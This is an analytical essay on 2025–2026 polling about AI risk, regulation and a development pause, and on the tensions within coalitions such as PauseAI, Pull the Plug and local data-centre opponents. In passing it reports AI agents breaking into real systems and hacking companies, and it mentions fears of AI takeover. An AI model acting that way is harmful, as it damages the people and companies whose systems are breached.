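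The writers who refuse AI altogether are closer in spirit to pause campaigners, but they addressed their letter to publishers. Publishers can refuse to publish machine-written novels and readers can decline to buy them, but neither can stop a company from training the next model.

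## Does public worry about AI amount to support for a pause?

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, and large majorities want rules for the companies that build it. Fewer want development to stop, and only a small share treat AI as a top political issue. Campaigners often treat worry about AI, support for regulation, support for a pause and willingness to act as the same thing, although the figures for the four differ widely in surveys from 2025 and 2026.

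### Worry

How much worry pollsters find depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely. When YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). When The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, as Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

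Polls also differ on whether people like AI. HarrisX found in July 2026 that 56% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026). A few months earlier, an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters had found 26% favourable and 46% negative, The Washington Times (2026) reports. In NBC's poll 28% of voters held neither view, compared with 8% in HarrisX's, so a neutral answer may explain some of the gap, but it cannot explain why NBC also found more people with a negative view.

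Worry is common in Britain too. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,287 adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that AI products made 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries.

### Regulation

Regulation is more popular than any form of pause. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question included this tradeoff, which makes the result more convincing, but it didn't specify how much slower development would be.

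Other pollsters found majority support for regulation before the autumn. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In August, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out altogether, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May.

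People can want rules for AI without trusting the government to write them. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

People may also want regulation so that they can use AI with more confidence. Transformer reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that laws and regulation would make 72% of people in Britain more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Greenberg reports in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* that Elena Simperl of King's College London thinks the British public wants AI done better, not more slowly. But she was commenting on a study of AI's economic effects, and people could want AI to be both better and slower.

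### Two questions about a pause

Two American polls published two weeks apart in September 2026 show how much the wording matters. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults offered a choice between pausing and continuing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac's offered four choices, including slowing down. Public First, the London firm that ran Politico's poll, is separate from Brad Carson's American political group of the same name.

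| | Politico | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Option to halt | AI is "good enough", so pause development to reduce risks | Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated |
| Chose to halt | 48% | 30% |
| Chose to slow down | Not an option | 47% |
| Chose to continue for the benefits | 31% | Not an option in these words |
| Everyone else | 21% | 23%, including people who chose the other two options |

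The halt in Quinnipiac's poll was in one way the milder of the two, because it would end once somebody could evaluate the systems. It still got 18 points less support, most likely because respondents could choose a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

A campaigner could correctly combine Quinnipiac's two figures to say that 77% of Americans want companies to slow down or stop, and an opponent could correctly reply that 70% did not choose to stop. PauseAI cannot count everyone who chose "slow down" as a supporter, because that option also describes what Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked for that month.

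Two polls found large majorities in favor of developing AI carefully, but their questions made caution hard to reject and did not cover a halt. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% preferred speed even if it led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach in a December 2025 Fox News poll, even though its question included a better reason for speed, staying ahead of countries like China.

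#### Polls by campaigns

Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer in 2025 that a pause on AGI was "broadly popular". The best figure for that view comes from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. Its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the institute put both questions to the whole sample, more than a third of respondents must have supported both policies, even though the two are incompatible. These respondents may have been expressing a general wish for caution.

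The AI Policy Institute, which urges the public and policymakers to take action on AI, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states, including Maine, Ohio and Georgia, in February 2026 (*New Polling*, 2026). The results from these battleground states are useful for lobbying politicians in close races, but they do not represent the whole country. A campaign's poll can be accurate, but the campaign chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicise.

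### Did opinion move after Coxon's resignation?

The evidence is mixed. The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked several times whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% in September, after Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, so the large increase came before he resigned.

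Other surveys suggest that worry did rise in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken on 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about AI. These findings do not necessarily contradict Quinnipiac's, because Coxon's warning about superintelligence could make people more worried about humanity's future without changing what they expect from AI at work or at home.

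Polls on the speed of development are harder to compare. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly in a late September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) gives a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The two polls used different samples and questions, so the lower figure in September does not show that worry fell. The May poll shows that a majority held this view months before Coxon resigned.

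Even a clear increase would be hard to attribute to one resignation, because AI agents had broken into real systems that summer and company leaders called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's posts. About half of respondents to Politico's September poll thought AI leaders believed their own warnings of extinction, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### Data centres

More people oppose than favour data centres near their homes, but the share opposed depends partly on whether they can stay neutral. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, according to Teirstein and Yoder. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked about new data centres in people's own area, but let them choose neither side. In its *AI Topline* (2026), 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% chose neither.

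Many people who oppose AI data centres have practical reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed having one in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use (Texas Scorecard, 2026). People could give more than one reason, so these figures do not show how many also object to AI itself.

A Yale survey found that 53% of conservative Republicans opposed data centres in their local area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication programme, told Teirstein and Yoder that he wasn't sure he had ever seen a chart on which conservative Republicans were closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were. One possible reason is that developers want to build in rural, conservative places such as Box Elder County, Utah.

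### Party, sex and age

Democrats are more worried than Republicans on nearly every measure, but the size of the gap varies. The figures for Politico's poll compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Donald Trump.

| View | Poll | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
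| The risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 70% | 60% |
| Development should pause | Politico, September 2026 | 58% | 44% |
| Oppose a local AI data centre | Gallup | 75% | 63% |
| Oppose a local data centre, with a neutral option | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 57% | 38% |

Trump voters were divided over a pause, with 44% in favour and 40% preferring that development continue, while Harris voters favoured one by 58% to 28% (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

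Concern about extinction used to be slightly more common among conservatives than liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. De Simone wants to avoid this kind of split. Alex Beauchamp of Food and Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that the data centre campaign reminded him of the early opposition to fracking, which many Republicans shared before fracking became a partisan issue.

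Women are more pessimistic about AI than men. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 40% of women were optimistic about AI's development and 43% were pessimistic. Among men, 48% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic.

Results by age are less consistent. Blue Rose found people aged 18 to 34 more optimistic than those over 65, and Fox News found older voters more likely to think AI was moving too fast. But in the September AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Young people's views may be changing, since Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI that year.

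Expectations about jobs may be one reason. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 81% of people born between 1997 and 2008 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers. In a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want it restricted, according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026).

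### Which dangers persuade people?

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons more likely than any other issue to make the public see AI as a threat. This may be partly because such weapons combine the two fears.

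Transformer did not describe the method. The finding may come from the lab's March 2026 trial, which measured British adults' willingness to act. The issue people see as the greatest threat may not be the one they are most willing to act on. Someone alarmed by autonomous weapons might also prefer a weapons treaty to a pause in AI training.

Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons at the London march in February. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was widely covered that week, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it. People may say in a survey that a topic worries them and still need much of it explained at a protest.

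*AI risk communication for public mobilization* found more concern about jobs and children than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that campaigners could also raise extinction without reducing concern about immediate harms, but they did not test whether people recruited through fears about jobs then support a pause.

### Voting and acting

Few voters treat AI as a top issue. In The Argument's poll, 6% listed it among their two most important issues. About 2% of voters both thought extinction was likely and ranked AI that highly, while a quarter thought extinction was likely but did not. British priorities are similar. When ONS (2026), Britain's statistics office, asked in June about important issues facing the country, the most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%).

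Some voters may feel powerless rather than indifferent, although Jain's title suggests that voters don't care about extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voters who do care have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

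People can vote on an issue that isn't their top priority if it is on the ballot. In November 2026, voters approved 33 of 34 local restrictions on data centres. People can also act outside politics. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% of people deliberately limited their use of AI, largely for privacy and security reasons. This may slightly reduce a company's sales, but it gives politicians no reason to support a pause.

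### What a majority means for a coalition

Americans who want a pause and those who oppose a local AI data centre are not necessarily the same people. If 48% want a pause and 70% oppose a data centre, at least 18% must hold both views, because the figures add up to 118%. But if only 49% oppose a data centre, as Annenberg found, the two groups might not overlap at all. They probably do, since both views reflect distrust of the industry, but a coalition that assumes its supporters agree on everything could be badly mistaken.

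Independent safety standards are a more promising shared demand than a pause. The 86% support for them is too broad to come from one party, whereas a campaign for a pause would have to win over many of the 40% of Trump voters who want development to continue. The AP-NORC poll also found that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. A proposal to slow American companies without a treaty would therefore be harder to defend to Republicans, and one that ignored data centres' environmental effects would disappoint Democrats.

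Agreement can also shrink when a question names a specific policy. A YouGov poll in Britain found that 47% supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it. Support was 55% to 58% among Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters, but Reform UK voters were almost evenly divided, with 34% in favour and 31% opposed. A pause would also require specific choices, such as which systems to stop and what to do about China, and people who support the general idea could divide over them in the same way.

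## When do these coalitions hold, and when do they break?

People who disagree about what a pause should cover can still campaign together if their only immediate goal is to stop something. The Miami Herald describes several opponents of AI who were new to politics. Michael Grayston, the Austin pastor, became alarmed when a friend's relationship with an AI companion nearly destroyed a marriage. Jack Gardner, a musician in Boise, Idaho, discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music, and he and his wife Cathryn, a school band teacher, started a local group to call for legislation. Bart and Amy Snyder wanted to protect the water under their Indiana farm.

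All of them could oppose a bill that shielded AI companies from state law. Writing their own law would be harder. Presumably the pastor would want rules for chatbots, the Gardners would want rules on copyright, and the Snyders would want limits on data centres. Each would have to decide how much to give up for the others.

### Why it is easier to block a law than to write one

Opponents of a bill don't have to agree on what is wrong with it or what should replace it, because defeating it leaves the existing law in place. This is how 99 senators could vote against preemption in 2025. A bill also normally has to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president, so its opponents need to win at only one of these stages.

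People who write a law have to decide what it covers, who is exempt, how officials will enforce it and when it ends. Any of these decisions can lose them a supporter. A law on "advanced AI" might restrict software that a teachers' union wants in classrooms but not the simpler program that a nurses' union opposes. A dispute over a single exemption can defeat a bill, as it did with Maine's data centre moratorium.

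Enforcement causes similar trouble. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* reports that Sanders's office compared the prison terms in his superintelligence bill to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level agency to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may find these measures proportionate. A conservative who distrusts federal agencies might vote against the bill because of the agency alone.

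Even opponents who otherwise agree are divided over when, or whether, a halt should end. PauseAI, for example, would accept an end to one, but Stop AI would not.

But a coalition that can only block legislation will never get a pause if companies can carry on whenever Congress does nothing. The defeat of preemption kept states free to regulate, but it did not slow down any AI company, and supporters of preemption soon came back with new versions. Developers do need permission to build data centres, so a refusal stops construction. This helps explain why residents have won more often than pause campaigners.

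### An illustration with five groups

Agreement can disappear quickly as a bill gets longer. In a hypothetical example, five groups are considering a bill, and each has a 0.8 probability of accepting any given clause. Each group judges every clause separately and independently of the other groups, and backs the bill only if it accepts every clause.

The chance that all five groups back a bill with one clause is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. If the bill has three clauses, each group accepts all of them with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so the chance that all five groups do is 0.512 to the fifth power, or about 0.035. If only three groups need to agree, the chance is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five do.

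| Illustration: backers needed | One clause | Three clauses |
|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 0.33 | 0.035 |
| At least three groups | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Two extra clauses cut the chance of unanimous support by about nine-tenths, but cut the chance of getting three backers by a little less than half. Length therefore does the most proportional damage when a coalition needs every member. The chance of getting three backers falls further in percentage points, 42 against 29, but only because unanimous support was so unlikely to begin with. A campaign should ask for one thing if it needs every partner, but it can ask for more if it can succeed without two of them.

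By the same arithmetic, adding clauses to a bill helps its opponents. The chance that at least three of the five groups find something to reject is about 6% with one clause and 48% with three.

Real groups don't fit these assumptions. Groups with a similar outlook tend to accept the same clauses, which makes agreement more likely. If the five always agreed with one another, the chance of unanimous support would be 0.8 for one clause and 0.51 for three. Some disagreements are also much sharper than in the illustration. Food and Water Watch wants a national halt to data centre construction and ControlAI opposes one, so a bill with that clause is unlikely to win support from both.

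Adding a clause to a bill can attract supporters. A union might accept a rule it dislikes if the bill also makes employers report layoffs. Because legislators pass the laws, a small group with an influential senator on its side may matter more than three large groups without one.

### The London march of February 2026

PauseAI and Pull the Plug jointly organised the London march on 28 February, although they opposed AI companies for different reasons. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had founded Pull the Plug only a few months earlier. Transformer estimated that about 300 people attended at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

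The marchers walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Global Action Plan, an environmental group, supported the march and coordinated protests against data centres around Britain that weekend. Many of the marchers brought up data centres and water.

The speeches were just as mixed. Transformer reports that PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, which one marcher disputed. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time.

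The marchers wanted different things too. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators carried a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician called Andy wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe. He worried mainly about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip scenario, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

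Outside Google DeepMind, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". The phrase worked because people with different demands could all chant it without discussing which systems to restrict, or for how long. PauseAI wants companies to stop training stronger models, an illustrator might want them to stop selling image generators, and a resident might want them to stop building next door. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners could talk about both present harms and extreme future scenarios without setting one against the other.

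After the march, the two groups held the assembly where, in PauseAI's disputed account, people with other concerns came round to a pause.

Some of the people most worried about extinction left unhappy. Kai Williams quotes one of them, the programmer Phil Hazelden, in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Hazelden thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and disliked what he called a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", which he did not want to support. He favoured alliances between groups with deep disagreements, but did not feel that Pull the Plug was cooperating with him. A mixed programme attracts more people, but it also makes them part of the audience for speeches they may dislike.

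#### Two marches in the autumn

By the autumn, the two groups were leading separate marches. PauseAI's British chapter protested at Downing Street in September. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that it returned on 21 November with about 1,000 people, in what the chapter called its largest rally so far. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS, gives a similar figure. Most of the marchers were young, and they walked to Downing Street from near the BBC's headquarters.

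Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people between the same two places, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* had invited "any and all organisations and individuals" concerned about AI. Data centres were much more prominent than in February. Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* reports that 35 people came by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting a huge data centre planned near Great Torrington. A campaigner from east London spoke against another planned for the site of the old Truman Brewery in Brick Lane.

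Pull the Plug also held another assembly that afternoon, to discuss the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

The two groups may have marched separately without having quarrelled, since each march could attract people the other might have put off. Hazelden would probably have disliked the December march, where a Pull the Plug organiser described AI as "extractive capitalism at its worst", and a Devon farmer worried about drought may not want to hear about superintelligence. But the government then faced two smaller crowds with different demands. The attendance figures cannot show which approach works better, because Jacob Coxon's resignation had made AI a much bigger news story between February and November.

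### Could AI's opponents agree on one goal?

Williams doubts that AI's opponents can form an effective national coalition. He accepts that many Americans dislike AI, but thinks they disagree too much about what the threat is and what to do about it. He was writing in April 2026, soon after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed their data centre moratorium, and thought the industry was more likely to keep growing.

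Local campaigns are his best example of diverse coalitions that work. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a billion-dollar data centre. One organiser said the opponents ranged from goths with nose rings to "grandmas with walkers". The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew.

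That coalition only had to agree about one building. Williams warns that people who win such a fight may lose interest in AI, and cites a *Wired* report that the factories supplying data centres with servers and electrical equipment face almost no opposition.

Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, told Williams that the head of the AFL-CIO would probably have no clear answer if asked what the federation wanted from AI policy. Merchant also said that Sanders's talk of extinction was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some of them think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving, whereas the safety camp fears AI mainly because it is improving so fast.

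Elections can also turn possible allies into opponents. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by Brad Carson, who campaigns for AI safeguards, backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the California state senator best known for AI safety bills, was running for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

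Williams's own reporting gives some reason for hope. On 21 March he attended "Stop the AI Race" in San Francisco, which he calls the largest AI safety protest in US history. About 200 people came, compared with around 25 at earlier American protests. The main organiser, Michaël Trazzi, asked for a conditional pause, in which each company would stop if all the others did. He told Williams that he wanted a demand company leaders and staff could support, rather than the biggest possible protest. Most people Williams talked to feared an AI takeover, but several speakers worried about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves.

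Williams thinks Trazzi attracted a wider group by leaving out the details of a pause. Someone would have to settle those details before any company could pause, starting with who checks that its rivals have paused too.

Events since April have not removed Williams's doubt. Opponents from left and right have shared a stage, and many groups signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but Congress has passed neither Sanders's data centre moratorium nor his ban on superintelligence.

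#### The comparison with climate campaigns

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab is more hopeful, though not confident. She told Transformer that AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement because both deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate". Some climate groups try to change public thinking, for instance by making "climate emergency" an ordinary phrase. Others protest, buy shares in energy companies to put pressure on them, or work to elect green candidates. She thinks this mixture works because the groups have a common goal, which AI's critics still lack.

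The comparison with climate groups makes AI campaigners look slightly better off than they are. Climate groups can measure their progress by temperatures and emissions, but AI campaigners have no equivalent measures. Environmentalists also fought over nuclear power despite sharing a goal.

"Slow down" is the obvious shared goal, but it means little to people who think AI is overhyped. "Democratic control" might suit more opponents of rapid AI development. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of research on how movements present their causes, cites a study of women's protest in Chile that offers a precedent. The Chilean left of the 1950s and 1960s talked only about the working class and had no place for feminism. In the 1980s, under the dictatorship, the demand for a "return to democracy" was broad enough to include feminists and many others.

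PauseAI and Pull the Plug already share a similar goal. Democratic control is one of PauseAI's conditions for ending a pause, and Pull the Plug wants to end what it calls "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI". But while Chileans had a fairly clear idea of what a return to democracy would involve, democratic control of AI could mean a treaty, an act of Congress, a citizens' assembly or a vote in one township.

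### What the nuclear disarmament movement argued about

Campaigners against nuclear weapons shared a fear but still argued constantly. In a 1993 study, the sociologist Robert Benford classified disputes within the disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, by what people disagreed about. As Benford and Snow summarise it, some disputes were about the problem and who was to blame, some were about the remedy, and others were about how to describe the situation so that as many people as possible would join.

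The activists blamed the nuclear danger on many things, including moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the United States and the Soviet Union. According to *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, the Austin groups disagreed about whether to focus on underlying causes, such as the weapons industry's power, or on particular policies and politicians.

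Benford found these disputes throughout the movement and concluded that they both harmed and helped it. He studied only one city, so his findings cannot establish how often such disputes destroy a coalition, but his three categories also fit arguments about AI.

The argument over whether extinction warnings are hype is a disagreement about what the problem is. Axios noted that Sanders sided with the "doomers" in this argument when he proposed banning superintelligence. This kind of disagreement makes it hard to hold a coalition together, because an ethics critic who thinks the warnings help AI companies may feel that sharing a platform with PauseAI also helps those companies.

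PauseAI wants a treaty, while Pull the Plug wants binding citizens' assemblies. Pull the Plug says in *About Us* that it is "not against tech, nor are we anti-AI" and promises to set up its own assembly if the government refuses to. The two groups could march together because both want to take decisions away from the companies, and they would come into conflict only if an assembly voted to let development continue. A coalition can put off a dispute like this for years, until someone has to write the law.

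Benford and Snow report some evidence that a group's account of the problem limits which remedies seem reasonable to it. Pull the Plug fits this pattern, since it objects to undemocratic decisions and wants a more democratic process. The pattern does not always hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Émile Torres both want AI development stopped, though they disagree about almost everything else.

Campaigners also disagree about whether their message should start with extinction. Some research on messaging suggests that it should not. However, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI's British chapter within days in September 2026. The chapter's director, Joseph Miller, said that after Coxon told the world AI might kill everyone, "suddenly the message clicks". But the chapter had been giving the same warning for three years, and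 only Miller and one other person attended its first protest. The new supporters may have responded more to a credible insider and to news of AI agents hacking companies than to the warning itself.

In a separate study of the disarmament movement, Benford found that activists who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. They overcame this by talking about duty. Will Fithian, a Berkeley professor, did something similar at "Stop the AI Race". He had come straight from his son's sixth birthday party, and said he would one day tell the boy about "the grownups who showed up when it mattered most".

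Disputes over the message are usually the easiest to manage, because two groups can say different things to different audiences, though this is much harder when they appear together.

### What might hold a coalition together?

The remedy campaigners propose most often is to agree on one narrow demand. A California ballot measure from the disarmament campaign shows how this can help. *The Role of Ideas* recounts that the organisers first asked voters to freeze the development of nuclear weapons and spend some of the weapons money on "human needs". Polls showed that the measure would fail, so they removed the spending part, and it passed. But the measure only required the governor to send Washington a letter urging a freeze, so the organisers did not have to decide how to enforce one.

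Research on homelessness campaigns also supports making clear demands. In a study of 15 organisations in eight American cities, the factor most consistently linked to achieving their goals was a clear account of the problem or the remedy. For example, asking service providers to improve conditions in shelters was clearer than blaming "the government" for homelessness. Someone local could grant most of these demands, so the finding applies more directly to a county dispute over a data centre than to a campaign for a treaty with China.

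People can support a narrow demand for different reasons. Two researchers who studied West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s suggested that a campaign can attract more groups by covering more problems, as long as people see a plausible connection between them. Activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, for example, brought in peace, environmental, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. But other studies reviewed by Benford and Snow found that when movements took on extra causes, their members argued more about ideological purity and about who was in charge of what. PauseAI welcomes many complaints but makes one demand, which looks like a sensible compromise, though it still has to persuade people who joined over jobs or copyright that a pause would help them.

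Coalitions can also hold by dividing up the work. The American movement against the death penalty developed one wing that campaigned for abolition and another of lawyers who tried to save individual clients. Saving one prisoner did not make abolition any less likely, and the two wings recognised that they needed each other.

Some AI campaigns complement each other in the same way. Researchers who document dangerous behaviour in models make PauseAI's lobbying easier, and a union contract does not prevent a treaty. A weak testing law is different, because if it succeeds, people who want a pause could lose their chance of getting one. Dividing the work also requires some respect for what the others are doing. Critics who think extinction warnings are advertising are unlikely to see the people who issue them as essential.

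Separate names make it clearer who is responsible for what. This was one practical argument for PauseAI's break with PauseAI US, and moderates can benefit from a radical flank only if the public can tell the groups apart. PauseAI and Pull the Plug kept their own names when they marched together, but this did not address Hazelden's objection, which was to the speeches. Organisers of a joint event could agree beforehand on how to divide the speaking time and tell the crowd that each speaker represents only one group.

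The least demanding coalition is a temporary alliance on a single bill. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, Wiener's California bill on AI safety, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. The alliance did not require the union to adopt the safety camp's philosophy or the bill's supporters to take a position on digital replicas of actors. Rivals in other contests can also form such an alliance. Carson's and Sanders's supporters could oppose each other in a spring primary and still back the same bill in the autumn.

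These alliances are best suited to blocking bills, because their work is mostly over once a bill fails. An alliance that passes a law has more to do, because officials still have to write detailed rules, companies may challenge the law in court, and a later legislature can weaken it, as Colorado's did. Groups that form a temporary alliance to pass a law could agree before the vote on who will stay to defend it and who will pay for that work.
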